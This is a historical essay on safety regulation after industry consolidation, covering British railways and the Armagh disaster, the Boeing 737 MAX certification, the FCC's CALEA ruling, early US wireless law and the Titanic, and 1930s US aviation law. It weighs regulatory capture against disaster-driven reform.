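The Commission was abolished just as the merged companies were establishing themselves, which looks suspicious, but the recorded complaints are mostly about money. A critic in the Commons, quoted in Hansard, said that supervising railways had cost £1,972 a year at first and £17,000 in the Commission's first year. The companies were also asking for very few new lines by 1850, so the Commission had less to do. Neither point rules out pressure from the railways, but the case for capture needs evidence that they sought the abolition. There were still inspectors after the abolition. Their number fell from three to two in 1850, returned to three in 1853 and rose to four in 1867.

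The inspectors' legal powers had not kept up with the traffic. By 1886 they could investigate accidents and delay the opening of a new line until its equipment satisfied them, but they could not make a company change anything on a line already open. Laws of 1871, 1873 and 1878 required companies to report their accidents and their progress with the block system, interlocking and brakes, in the hope that publicity would shame the slow ones.

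Francis Channing, a Liberal MP, criticised this arrangement when he proposed a bill to make inspectors' advice binding. In the debate (Hansard, *Bill 97 Second Reading*), he said that an inspector investigating an accident at Cowdenbeath in 1882 had complained of repeatedly and urgently warning the North British Railway about its branch lines, without result. The published returns could also be false. The Somerset & Dorset had reported working its single line on the block system, but a fatal accident in February 1886 showed that it did not.

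The Board sometimes made a company improve its old lines by waiting until the company needed a new Act of Parliament and then holding up the bill until the improvements were made. Channing thought Parliament should give the Board this power openly, so that it would not have to rely on "stratagem and obstruction".

### Armagh and the Act of 1889

On 12 June 1889 a crowded excursion train stalled on a hill outside Armagh, in the north of Ireland. The crew uncoupled the rear carriages so that the engine could take the front ones on, but the rear carriages ran back down the hill into the next train. The collision killed 78 people and injured 260, according to the official report, which Sir Michael Hicks Beach, president of the Board of Trade, read to the Commons (Hansard). The report concluded that an automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision. The excursion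 train's continuous brake was not automatic, so it stopped working when the crew uncoupled the carriages. Under the block system the second train would still have been standing in Armagh station.

The line belonged to the Great Northern Railway of Ireland. According to Hansard, Hicks Beach confirmed in July, in answer to a question, that the line did not meet the Board's standards and that the Board could not force the company to follow its advice. Parliament passed the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* before the end of August. The Act let the Board order any company to adopt the block system, interlocking and automatic continuous brakes on its passenger lines by a deadline the Board set.

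| Railway and date | Equipment | Extent of adoption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All double-track lines, end of 1885 | Block system | 9,583 of 10,479 miles (91%) | Hansard |
| Great Northern of Ireland, July 1889 | Block system | 23 of 518 miles (4%) | Hansard |
| Great Northern of Ireland, July 1889 | Brakes meeting the Board's requirements | None | Hansard |
| Great Northern of Ireland, during 1890 | Block system, newly installed | 16 miles, on a network of 541 | Hansard |
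| Great Northern of Ireland, 1891 | Interlocking as the inspectors required | 125 of 473 cases (26%) | Hansard |

The figures for 1890 and 1891 come from an MP who was complaining about slow progress. They suggest that the worst companies did not change immediately, even when the Board could compel them.

Most British companies had installed the block system on their main routes well before the law required it. *On the Fixed Signals of Railways*, an engineering text of 1874, reported that the chief English railways already used it on their busiest lines. The remaining gaps were largely on lines that earned little or nothing. In 1886 A. J. Mundella, the president of the Board of Trade, told MPs about a well-equipped railway that ran beside one that paid no dividends, had no interlocking and suffered repeated accidents. The 1889 Act addressed this by letting companies borrow for safety work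 on terms that could put the new lenders ahead of existing ones.

Channing said that nearly half the vehicles of the London & North Western, the largest railway company, still had a brake that fell short of the Board's requirements. David Plunket, one of its directors, replied that the company was now installing the best brake yet invented. Lack of money could not explain the delay. Consolidation may have helped to spread the block system by giving more lines a rich owner, but it also left the largest company free to ignore advice it disliked.

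### Was the delay capture or policy?

In 1877 a royal commission recommended giving the Board of Trade compulsory powers, and in 1884 a Liberal government accepted the principle in a bill. The commission's recommendation is a reasonable benchmark for the public interest because officials chose it at the time, and by that benchmark Parliament acted twelve years late.

*No Good Reason for the Government to Interfere* (Esbester, 2006), a study of railway workers' safety, describes how railway companies used their strength in Parliament to oppose or neutralise bills, and promised to make improvements voluntarily. According to the study, governments accepted that promise on continuous brakes until the Armagh rail disaster. Parliament had stopped members with a personal interest from sitting on the committees that judged individual railway schemes, according to UK Parliament. Nothing similar kept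 railway directors out of debates on general safety law.

Several railway directors spoke on Channing's bill in 1886, and none opposed it outright. Sir Joseph Pease of the North-Eastern agreed to a second reading if a select committee then heard the companies' evidence, and the government took the same position. Parliament dissolved that summer after the defeat of Irish Home Rule, and the bill did not become law. On this evidence, politics contributed as much as the railways to the bill's failure.

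Others resisted compulsion because they thought it would make railways less safe. Mundella warned MPs against moving responsibility from the directors to his own department. Edward Stanhope, a Conservative, feared that official approval would stop engineers inventing and keep the existing equipment in use. The inspectors shared some of these doubts. Colonel Sir Francis Marindin of the Board's Railway Department told a royal commission in 1899 that more powers would take responsibility away from the companies, where it belonged. He said this ten years after Armagh, when the Board already had compulsory powers over passenger trains.

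The argument assumed that accidents cost companies enough to make them careful, but MPs disagreed about whether they did. Channing calculated that compensation for injuries came to less than 1% of working expenses. J. C. Bolton of the Caledonian Railway answered that one recent accident had cost his company £55,000, equal to about a 1% dividend for the year, when the fares on the train came to £10.

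The fear that rules would freeze technology was a better argument against some rules than others. Brakes were still changing in the 1880s, and Pease said that experts had not agreed on the best type, but the Board had never needed to choose one. After brake trials at Newark in 1875, it sent the companies a list of what a good brake must do, such as act instantly and apply itself if the train came apart. The 1889 Act used the same approach. According to Hansard, Lord Balfour, who presented the bill to the Lords, said that any brake meeting five conditions would be acceptable and that several already in service met them. Parliament could have passed such a law a decade earlier without stopping anyone from inventing a better brake.

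The clearest sign of industry influence is the 1889 Act's omission of wagon couplings. Shunters had to step between wagons to couple them, and many died there. Hicks Beach's original bill covered couplings, but according to Hansard he told the Commons in July that he had met "very large and persistent opposition" to that part, and he dropped it as a result. Walter M'Laren, the MP for the railway town of Crewe, blamed private wagon owners more than the railway companies. In 1899 alone, 582 railway workers died and 15,584 were injured, though not all in coupling. Parliament did not give the Board general powers to protect them until 1900.

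By Carpenter and Moss's test, the coupling clause is a fairly good case of capture, though by wagon owners as much as by railways. The long delay over brakes is a plausible case of weak corrosive capture, mixed with a sincere theory about responsibility that also suited the companies. Travel still became much safer for passengers under the old system. Mundella put the proportion killed while travelling at one in 5.5 million in 1874 and one in 116 million in 1885, although 1885 was an unusually good year.

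The link to consolidation is weaker still. Railway interests were already strong in Parliament during the Mania, when MPs overrode many of the old Railway Board's recommendations and most of the mergers had yet to happen. Mergers also gave reformers an argument for regulation. In 1889 Gavin Clark, supporting shorter hours for signalmen and drivers, told MPs that Parliament should control the railways more closely because they were a monopoly.

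### Boeing and delegated certification

In 1997 Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas, its last American rival in large airliners. The merger did not follow a speculative boom and crash, so it is a comparison case, but it shows what can happen when a national regulator has only one large manufacturer to supervise and that company's engineers do much of the checking.

The FAA has long lacked the staff to examine every part of a new aircraft. Since the 1950s Congress has allowed it to appoint private individuals, many of them the manufacturer's own employees, to approve some of the work. For decades the FAA approved these engineers individually and dealt with them directly. A 2005 rule let it delegate to a company itself. Boeing received this authority in 2009, and its managers then chose the people who acted for the FAA. There were about 1,500 of them, while the FAA office that supervised Boeing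 had about 45 staff.

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after Airbus had begun selling a more efficient version of its A320. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development and persuaded the FAA to leave it out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on flights from Jakarta in October 2018 and Addis Ababa in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in all.

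It is easier here than in Victorian Britain to establish what the regulator should have done, because the law obliged the FAA to certify only safe designs. There is also evidence that some decisions shifted in Boeing's favour. In a September 2020 report, the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee described how FAA managers had overruled their own specialists, who wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables, a change Boeing had opposed. The staff also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who worked on the FAA's behalf perceived undue pressure.

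Manufacturers also lobbied openly for a clause in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 that required the agency to fully delegate the tasks in a company's approved manual, unless safety or the public interest called for a limit. President Trump signed the act 24 days before the first MAX crash. The clause cannot explain the MAX's approval, because the FAA had certified the aircraft in March 2017.

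Some of the worst conduct in the 737 MAX case was deception rather than capture. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing would have had less need to deceive a regulator that already served it. Its motive also came from competition, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

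If the merger mattered, it was probably because it made the FAA more dependent on one company for knowledge. Nolan McCarty, in a study summarised by Moss and Carpenter, argues that regulators of very complex products may appear to favour an industry simply because they need its information. The public may still do better than it would under a ban or with no regulation. However, delegation was already decades old in 1997, and other manufacturers use it too. The case is better evidence of weak capture in particular decisions than of the merger capturing the FAA in general.

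Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which kept delegation but restored the requirement that the FAA approve the individual employees who act for it. Managers who interfere with those employees face penalties. The agency must also check the assumptions about how pilots will react to a critical new feature before it delegates work on that feature.

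In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts at the factory. The FAA then limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month. In September 2025 the agency allowed Boeing to resume issuing some final airworthiness certificates for its own aircraft, a task the FAA had taken back after the crashes.

### The FCC's ruling on network security

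A more recent dispute concerns the American telephone companies that emerged from the telecoms shakeout, along with smaller carriers. In September 2024 it became public that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by China, had broken into at least eight US communications companies. The group used weaknesses that were already publicly known, according to *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), an order by the industry's regulator, the Federal Communications Commission. Better routine maintenance might have kept the hackers out.

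In response, the FCC adopted a ruling on 15 January 2025, five days before a change of president. It was based on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), a 1994 wiretapping law. Section 105 requires carriers to ensure that nobody intercepts calls on their switching premises without lawful authority. The commission now read this as a duty to secure the whole network, and said carriers would be unlikely to meet it without basics such as changing default passwords and using multifactor authentication. Jessica Rosenworcel, then its chair, said "We do not have the luxury of waiting", according to Telecompetitor's *FCC Chair Addresses Cybersecurity, Says CALEA Requires Network Vigilance* (2024), an article updated after the vote. The FCC also proposed rules that would have required a wide range of companies to write and carry out security plans.

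Three trade associations for wireless, cable and broadband companies asked the FCC in February to cancel the ruling. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, filed an opposition. In October the associations wrote again and listed what carriers had done since the attack, such as fixing known flaws faster and sharing information about threats. On 20 November the commission voted two to one to withdraw the ruling and the proposed rules.

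The FCC majority held that section 105 covers only switching premises and the interception of calls as they happen, whereas the ruling also covered stored data and entire company networks. It also held that it could not enforce CALEA without first making detailed rules and taking public comment. It objected on practical grounds that the ruling was too vague for carriers to know which weaknesses to fix and too rigid for companies of different sizes. Carr (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, added that intelligence officials had warned him that such a ruling would discourage companies from cooperating.

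The only dissenter, Anna Gomez, called the ruling the agency's only meaningful response to the Salt Typhoon attack and argued that voluntary cooperation had already failed to prevent it (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, 2025). Without a binding standard, she wrote, nobody could judge after the next breach which precautions a carrier should have taken. She also read section 105 as placing a real security duty on carriers, and noted that the majority had listed other cybersecurity requirements with approval. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), the trade associations welcomed the vote, saying that it preserved the agility they needed.

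The industry asked for a change and got it, so this case easily meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test. Showing that the lobbying caused the result is much harder. Carr dissented from the ruling in January, a month before the associations filed their petition, and he became chair as a result of the presidential election. He might well have withdrawn the ruling without being asked. The role of consolidation is also doubtful, because trade associations let large and small carriers lobby together. The two sides also dispute the public-interest benchmark, because they read the same statute differently.

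The FCC's treatment of the proposed rules is better evidence for capture. Its legal objections to the ruling would justify withdrawing the ruling, but not the proposal, which was a plan to make rules through public comment, the procedure the majority said CALEA required. The proposal also relied on several laws besides CALEA. Gomez had asked her colleagues to use that procedure to refine the requirements together, and they declined. The FCC said it preferred targeted measures to one set of rules for every licensee. Its order replaced the proposal with commitments from the carriers, much as British governments once accepted the railways' promises about brakes.

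## The view that disasters, not market structure, make the rules

Parliament made better brakes and signalling compulsory within three months of the Armagh collision, twelve years after a royal commission had recommended it. The railway industry did not become more concentrated in those three months. People who hold this view rely heavily on such timing. They think that public alarm after a disaster produces safety law, and that mergers mostly determine which companies remain to follow it.

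### How a disaster becomes a rule

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that officials can know about a problem for years without acting on it, and that something has to push it to their attention. *During Disaster* (2021), an article on the theory, explains that these pushes, which he called focusing events, included disasters, powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland later narrowed the term to sudden and relatively rare events, which researchers could study systematically.

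The remedy seldom comes from the disaster itself. Officials, experts and lobbyists often have proposals ready, and the disaster creates a chance for one of them to be adopted. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article, calls this a "window of opportunity", drawing on Kingdon's work. Interest groups then compete over what the event means. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that after natural disasters and industrial accidents some groups try to widen the debate and others try to contain it. A company whose practices contributed to the deaths has reason to contain it.

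If this view is right, safety laws should follow disasters more closely than mergers, and they should fix the faults those disasters exposed. If market structure matters more, the laws should change when ownership changes, and their terms should suit the surviving companies. American wireless telegraphy and aviation allow a comparison because both industries had disasters within a few years of a shakeout.

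### Wireless shares and wireless service

In 1901, at the start of the American wireless boom, promoters in Philadelphia acquired old wireless patents and set up a company with nine regional subsidiaries, which together had a nominal capital of $55 million. In *Fools and Their Money*, a series of magazine exposés, Fayant (1907) followed $50 that an investor put into one subsidiary, Federal Wireless, at the start of 1902. Federal advertised a service between New York and Philadelphia but never opened it. After three mergers and a cut in capital, the investor's holding was worth 85 cents by late 1906.

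United Wireless then took over American De Forest's business, the last company in that chain. Its executive committee raised the share price whenever it chose, eventually to $50, while most buyers could not transfer their shares until 1911. The New York Times' *Government Raids United Wireless* (1910) reported that investigators believed 28,000 shareholders stood to lose more than $20 million and that the company's actual assets were worth about $400,000. Post Office inspectors arrested the company's president and first vice-president on 15 June 1910, and the fraud convictions followed in May 1911.

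United was still the largest supplier of wireless to ships using American ports. Chamberlain (1911), the official in charge of ship wireless, reports in *Annual Report of the Commissioner of Navigation* that United had about 70 stations on land and had equipped 438 vessels by November 1911. Marconi had equipped 167 of the passenger ships that American law covered. Marconi's takeover of United grew out of a patent suit. United had no defence, and its receivers settled the suit in March 1912. White reports in *Early Radio Industry Development (1897-1914)* that shareholders got back perhaps a tenth of their money.

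### Stations that refused to answer

Wireless companies normally leased their sets to shipowners and supplied the operators. Marconi built shore stations in all the main maritime countries and forbade them to handle messages from ships that did not lease Marconi equipment. If the companies refuse each other's messages, a Marconi set can reach only Marconi stations and a rival set only the others. Shipowners will then tend to choose the larger network, even if its equipment is worse or costs more. If every station has to answer every ship, the companies have to compete on price and quality, and a distress call has more chance of reaching someone.

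The refusals became a diplomatic issue in 1902. Prince Henry of Prussia, sailing home from the United States, tried to send President Roosevelt a message of thanks, but the Marconi station at Nantucket would not take it because the ship had German equipment. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) describes how the prince complained to his brother, the Kaiser, whose government called an international conference in Berlin in 1903. The British and Italian delegates did not support the conference's proposals. A second conference in 1906 agreed on a treaty requiring ship and shore stations to exchange messages whatever system they used.

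American delegates signed the treaty, but the Senate did not ratify it until 3 April 1912. The New York Herald's *President Moves to Stop Mob Rule of Wireless* (1912) attributed much of the delay to John Griggs, a lawyer for Marconi and other wireless companies.

The U.S. Congress had meanwhile ended the refusals in another way. Its *Act to require apparatus and operators for radio communication* (1910), usually called the Wireless Ship Act, made it illegal for many passenger ships to leave an American port without an efficient wireless set. The Act's second section counted a set as efficient only if the company that installed it had promised in writing to exchange messages with other systems and actually did so. A company that kept refusing would lose its customers on American routes. Marconi gave the Cunard line a written promise on 18 August 1910, eight weeks after the president signed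 the Act, but reserved its patent rights. The text plainly made commercial companies communicate with each other, although Howeth writes that the Act did nothing to that end.

The structure of the industry explains the 1910 Act's rule on exchanging messages between rival systems better than the disaster that prompted the Act. In January 1909 the liner *Republic* collided with another ship off Nantucket, and its call for help reached a Marconi shore station and ships that came to the rescue. The *Republic* and the *Baltic*, which took off the passengers, belonged to a line that used Marconi equipment, so no rival system had to relay anything. Chamberlain says the rule came almost directly from the Berlin treaty, which aimed to prevent an international monopoly. The collision helps to explain why there was a bill to put the rule in.

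### From the *Republic* to the Radio Act

The table lists the main events at sea and in Congress beside those in the industry. Most of the dates come from Howeth and from White's *Early Government Regulation (1903-1941)*.

| Month | At sea and in government | In the wireless industry |
|---|---|---|
| January 1909 | The *Republic* collides with the *Florida*; rescuers save about 1,650 people | |
| February 1909 | President Roosevelt and a House committee back compulsory ship wireless | Wireless companies support the bill |
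| March 1909 | Congress adjourns without passing it | |
| June 1910 | The president signs the Wireless Ship Act on the 24th | Inspectors raid United Wireless on the 15th |
| May 1911 | | Court convicts five United Wireless men |
| July 1911 | The Wireless Ship Act takes effect | |
| November 1911 | The *Prinz Joachim* runs aground in the Bahamas | |
| February 1912 | Senators rewrite a bill to license radio stations and reopen the Berlin treaty | |
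| March 1912 | | Marconi settles with United's receivers |
| April 1912 | The Senate ratifies the treaty on the 3rd; the *Titanic* sinks on the 15th | |
| July 1912 | The president signs stricter rules for ship wireless | |
| August 1912 | The president signs the Radio Act | Marconi's magazine announces near-total control of the American business |

Congress passed the Wireless Ship Act seventeen months after the *Republic* collision. *Great Expectations* (Magoun and Pollock, 2012) says that the sinking forced a reluctant Congress to act, but it did so only after a failed bill and a long session on tariffs. The raid on United Wireless came five days before the House vote, but the Senate had already passed the bill, so the raid cannot have prompted the legislation.

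The wireless companies had no reason to fight an equipment mandate, which brought them customers without controlling how they worked. Steamship owners, however, feared that the wireless companies would combine and raise the rents they charged. An early version of the bill offered shipowners a defence against prosecution if that happened, but Congress left it out of the final Act.

Many ships would have carried wireless without the Act. According to the *Annual Report of the Commissioner of Navigation* (Chamberlain, 1910), 370 of the 555 steamers that the Act would cover already had it in September 1910. Two companies had supplied 313 of these, or 85%, so the market was concentrated well before United collapsed. Enforcement was limited. Congress gave the new inspection service $7,000 of the $10,000 it had requested, which paid for three inspectors to cover ships that left port more than 10,000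 times a year.

The Act required only one operator, so a ship's wireless could go unattended while he slept. When the *Prinz Joachim* struck a reef before dawn in November 1911, six shore stations heard its calls, one of them 1,100 miles away in New York, but no ship answered for hours. William Jennings Bryan, who had run for president three times and was influential in the new Congress, was a passenger. In the spring he helped hurry along a bill to amend the Act. His role fits Kingdon's category of personal experience, although he held no seat in Congress.

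In his November 1911 report, Chamberlain advised gaining another year or two of experience before extending the Act to more kinds of ship. Five months later the *Titanic* sank and more than 1,500 people died. The *Californian* was less than 20 miles away, but its only operator was asleep. The operator on the *Carpathia*, 58 miles away, heard the call because he had gone back to his set after finishing work. Congress did not wait for more experience, and its law of 23 July 1912 required two operators, with one always on duty, and emergency power that could run the transmitter for at least four hours. The law also covered the Great Lakes and, from 1913, large ocean-going cargo ships.

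Disasters explain nearly all of that law. It required a second operator to address failures that the *Prinz Joachim* and the *Titanic* had exposed, and emergency power to address the problem on the *Republic*, whose operator had to use batteries after water stopped the ship's generators. The president signed the law fourteen weeks after the *Titanic* sank. Drafting had begun before the sinking, but until then an official who wanted to wait had been advising Congress.

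### Who benefited from the Radio Act

The more important law was the Radio Act of 13 August 1912, which governed American radio until 1927. It required licences for operators and stations, divided up the wavelengths and gave distress calls top priority. Howeth says many people, at the time and since, have wrongly credited the act to the *Titanic* disaster. A Senate subcommittee had finished its work on the bill before the ship sank, and in his view the disaster only made sure that it passed.

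Bills with similar aims had been before Congress since 1910. The Greene and Depew bills of that year would have licensed operators, fined people for malicious interference and given distress calls priority. One of them passed the Senate and went no further. A House report warned that without regulation wireless "may in the future result in disaster". Douglas (1987), in *Inventing American Broadcasting*, thinks the problem had to affect many more people before both chambers would agree on a law.

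By April 1912, however, Congress had another reason to act. The other treaty members had withdrawn the United States' invitation to the next radio conference, in London in June, because the Senate had never ratified the Berlin treaty. The Senate then ratified the treaty, and the country needed a law to carry it out. Business had also lost some of its influence over Congress after the 1910 elections, according to Howeth. A radio law was therefore likely in 1912 even without the *Titanic*. The disaster probably brought it sooner and weakened the remaining opposition.

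It also affected who bore the burden of the law. In the hours after the collision, a false report spread that all the passengers were safe and the ship was under tow to Halifax. The captain of the *Titanic*'s sister ship later suggested that someone had combined fragments of two real messages, an inquiry about the passengers and a report from a steamer towing an oil tank. Newspapers blamed amateur operators, mostly boys and young men with home-made sets. The Marconi company complained of interference from "outside unrecognized stations", and its founder, Guglielmo Marconi, said in an interview that amateurs should be controlled.

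This resembles the containment that Birkland describes. The *Carpathia*'s operator, a Marconi employee, told senators that there were no rules on working hours and that the Marconi system could not detect a signal when nobody was listening. Both facts suggested that the companies were responsible. Congress did regulate the hours, but it restricted amateurs more. The Radio Act limited them to wavelengths of 200 metres or less, which engineers then considered useless.

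Even this restriction came partly from bargaining inside Congress. An earlier version of the bill had set the amateurs' limit at 300 metres, and Howeth lists the move to 200 among several changes, some of which the companies wanted. Companies also persuaded the government to shorten the Navy's reserved time in busy areas from the first 30 minutes of each hour to the first 15, but they failed to shrink the block of wavelengths reserved for the government. United Wireless seems to have influenced the law too, although it was bankrupt by then. In 1910 it had complained that foreign countries made it hard for Americans to get licences, and the 1912 Act gave American licences only to citizens.

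Marconi's own position is less clear. Its American company and two others filed objections to the bill in early 1912. John Bottomley, who represented the American company, said that year that it had taken care to let through "no bill detrimental to our work". Douglas found no other evidence of the company's part in the drafting. This shows that the company lobbied, but not that it got what it wanted, so by Carpenter and Moss's test it does not prove capture.

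Marconi did benefit from the compulsory equipment laws. *Of Interest to Wireless Shareholders* (Ocean Wireless News, August 1912), published in Marconi's own magazine, treated their spread as good news for investors. By Chamberlain's figures, United and Marconi together had supplied about 405 of the 488 passenger ships that the American Act covered in late 1911, or 83%. After Marconi took over United, the law required most of those shipowners to use a service that Marconi dominated. The rule about exchanging messages mattered less once Marconi had so few rivals whose messages it could refuse.

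### Aviation rules that came before the boom

Aviation's main safety statute came before the share boom. Until 1926 the U.S. federal government could not license pilots or decide whether a civil aircraft was fit to fly. The *Air Commerce Act* (1926) required the Secretary of Commerce to make rules for registering aircraft and gave the Commerce Department power over pilots, air traffic and aircraft safety.

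The Air Commerce Act of 1926 was partly a response to a disaster. The Navy's airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm in September 1925, and after the row that followed, President Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, which recommended civil regulation. But the strongest demand came from business. According to the FAA's account of its origins, industry leaders urged Coolidge to sign the law because they believed the aeroplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal action. The industry was still young and scattered, not yet a few large airlines, and it wanted safety rules because it needed the public to trust it.

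An industry can want a regulator before it has consolidated and before it has enough money to capture one, which is a problem for both of the other views as well.

The boom of 1927 to 1929, the stock market crash and the Post Office's consolidation of 1930 did not produce a new safety statute, and the 1926 Act stayed in force until 1938. An air crash did change how officials used the Act. On 31 March 1931 a Fokker airliner lost a wing over Kansas, killing everyone on board, including Knute Rockne, the University of Notre Dame's football coach. Until then the Aeronautics Branch, the Commerce Department office that regulated flying, had kept its accident findings secret. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission says public scrutiny after Rockne's death forced the branch to stop. The branch blamed a design flaw and banned the model from passenger service until the maker had corrected it.

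The policy of secrecy ended because a famous man died. It had suited manufacturers and airlines, and by 1931 fewer companies controlled the industry than in 1929. If market structure had been the main influence, the policy ought to have become harder to change.

### The air mail scandal and a senator's death

The consolidation of 1930 became a political scandal before it had any visible effect on safety. Senator Hugo Black of Alabama led an investigation into how Postmaster General Brown had steered the mail contracts to a few large airlines. In February 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt cancelled all the private contracts and had Army pilots fly the mail. After a series of fatal crashes, the government returned the work to private airlines under a new law that brought back competitive bidding and separated airlines from aircraft manufacturers. In *Taking Off*, a history of aviation policy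 between the wars, Johnson (2011) concludes that the upheaval had little long-term effect on the industry. Most of the large carriers survived under slightly different names.

Roosevelt also asked for a Federal Aviation Commission to study the whole industry. In January 1935 it recommended an independent agency for aviation, so the basic design of the later law existed before the next disaster.

On 6 May 1935 a Transcontinental and Western Air DC-2 crashed in Missouri, and Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico was among the dead. The Bureau of Air Commerce, successor to the Aeronautics Branch, investigated the crash. It was partly judging its own work, because it ran the radio beacons that guided airliners and had written the rules the airline was supposed to follow. The Senate held separate hearings, and in 1936 Time described five days of almost unanimous condemnation of the Bureau.

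More accidents kept air safety under discussion. Time's *Crash of the Week* reported that five major crashes in December 1936 and January 1937 led the Commerce Department to call some 200 aviation leaders to Washington. A year later, a new Northwest Airlines aircraft broke up in flight. The department suspended the airline's passenger licence, although the department had approved the aircraft. Time noted that Northwest had flown for eleven years without a fatal accident, and that observers thought the department was looking for someone else to blame.

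Even so, more than three years passed between Cutting's death and the Civil Aeronautics Act of 23 June 1938. Much of the delay came from rivalry inside the government. Officials at the Post Office and the Commerce Department did not want to lose control of air travel, according to *Civil Aeronautics Act (1938)*, an encyclopedia article. Until at least the summer of 1937, Roosevelt preferred to give the Interstate Commerce Commission authority over the airlines. Senator Pat McCarran's bill would have put the new agency outside the president's control, while Representative Clarence Lea's would have left him more control. Time's *Civil Aeronautics Authority* says the compromise kept most of what the administration wanted.

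The same encyclopedia article attributes Roosevelt's change of mind to a series of hearings, and he told both sponsors in January 1938 that he would support a new authority. The Northwest crash happened that month, but there is no evidence that it persuaded him. Johnson sees the Act mostly as a continuation of the policy Herbert Hoover began as Commerce Secretary of using federal power to help the industry grow. On that reading, neither the crashes nor the mergers were the main cause.

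### Safety and routes in the Act of 1938

The Act created a five-member Authority to regulate the airlines' business and make the safety rules, an Administrator to run the airways, and a three-member Air Safety Board to investigate accidents independently. Of the three, the disasters best explain the Board. After Cutting's death, Congress had heard at length what was wrong with a bureau investigating accidents that involved its own beacons and rules, and an independent board directly addressed that problem.

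The industry's structure explains the economic part of the law much better than disasters do. The U.S. Congress's *Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938* devoted a title to the economic regulation of air carriers. An airline now needed a certificate for each route, and airlines already flying in mid-1938 had a right to certificates for the routes they served. A new competitor had to show that the public needed its service. EBSCO's *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic* says that the airlines started the push for the legislation. They had lost money under the bidding rules of 1934, and protection from newcomers would have been attractive whether or not Cutting had died.

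The opening words of the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 state two purposes: to promote the development and safety of civil aeronautics, and to regulate it. The FAA's dual mandate, which Congress reconsidered after the ValuJet crash, repeated a combination that was already twenty years old when the FAA began. Congress gave one agency both jobs more because of the airlines and the officials who wanted to help them than because any disaster required it.

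### Disasters that changed little

A theory that focusing events produce regulation also has to explain the disasters that produced none. The loss of the British liner *Republic* helped to produce an American law but had no such effect in Britain. Hansard records that in April 1910 Sydney Buxton, the president of the Board of Trade, told the Commons that making ship wireless compulsory would be "premature", and that more and more British ships were fitting it voluntarily.

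Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended fourteen years of deadlock in Congress over who should clean up spills. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, because its damage was harder to see and people had already taken sides over nuclear power. So the effect of a disaster depends partly on the politics surrounding it, and a concentrated industry can be part of those politics.

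Lagos, Motevalli and colleagues reviewed air accidents from 1988 to 2003 and found that the ones they picked out as milestones had led to significant changes in policy, regulation and technology, all of them reactive. But a list of milestones leaves out the crashes that led to no change, so it cannot show how often a crash leads to reform. Birkland has since called his early theory rather mechanistic, because it implied too readily that focusing events, such as disasters, make governments learn about the real problem.

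The Air Safety Board is an example of how quickly a reform can be undone. In April 1940 Roosevelt sent Congress a reorganisation plan that abolished it and gave its work to a new Civil Aeronautics Board, which also awarded airline routes. The plan took effect on 30 June. American airlines had just gone 15 months without an accident, so there was no recent crash to make the Board's independence seem important. Airline managers and pilots objected, which does not fit the idea that the industry wanted a weaker investigator.

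Four fatal airline accidents followed within months. One of them, in Virginia on 31 August, killed Ernest Lundeen, a senator from Minnesota. Time's *Confession* reported that pilots and operators blamed the reorganisation for at least some of the accidents and found support in the new board's report on a crash in Utah. Four accidents are too few to prove them right, especially after an unusually safe period. Congress did not restore the Air Safety Board, and the United States did not have a separate body for investigating air accidents again until the NTSB opened in 1967.

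## Does money trouble make operators less safe?

The three views disagree about what happens to safety during a shakeout. If money trouble causes accidents, travel is dangerous while firms are losing money and failing, and should become safer once richer firms have taken over. Supporters of consolidation rely on this argument. It also matters to people who think disasters drive regulation, since a dangerous shakeout would lead to more disasters.

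Economists have tested the link between financial trouble and safety on American railroads and airlines, which had to report both accidents and finances. The data all come from after 1950, so they cover none of the core episodes, but some cover the airline shakeout that followed deregulation in 1978.

### Why a firm short of money might cut safety

An airline pays for training and maintenance continuously, but a crash costs it money only later and unpredictably. Savage points out in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that even a very careless airline may fly for several years before its crash rate visibly rises. Meanwhile, passengers cannot see the difference, so the airline can keep charging the same fares as its safer rivals.

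The less likely an airline is to survive until next year, the less it expects to lose from a crash then. Suppose that cutting a training course saves an airline $1 million this year but raises the chance of a crash next year by two percentage points, and that a crash costs $100 million. An airline that is sure to be in business next year would lose $2 million on average from the cut, so it keeps the course. An airline with a 40% chance of surviving until then would lose only $0.8 million on average, so it gains by cutting the course.

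Limited liability adds to the temptation to cut maintenance. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, explains that the shareholders of a bankrupt company lose no more than they invested. If a nearly insolvent airline cuts maintenance, the savings may keep it in business as long as it has no accident, but lenders and victims bear much of the loss if it does. Owners with little left to lose may therefore take a risk that the owners of a healthy airline would refuse.

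A company with no wish to gamble may still cut safety because it cannot raise the cash. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) cites the finance scholar Stewart Myers's argument that a company with heavy debts may turn down a good investment because much of the return would go to its lenders. By that logic, the danger in a shakeout depends on how investors financed the boom. The heavily indebted American railroads of the 1890s would have had more reason to skimp on safety than British railways in 1850.

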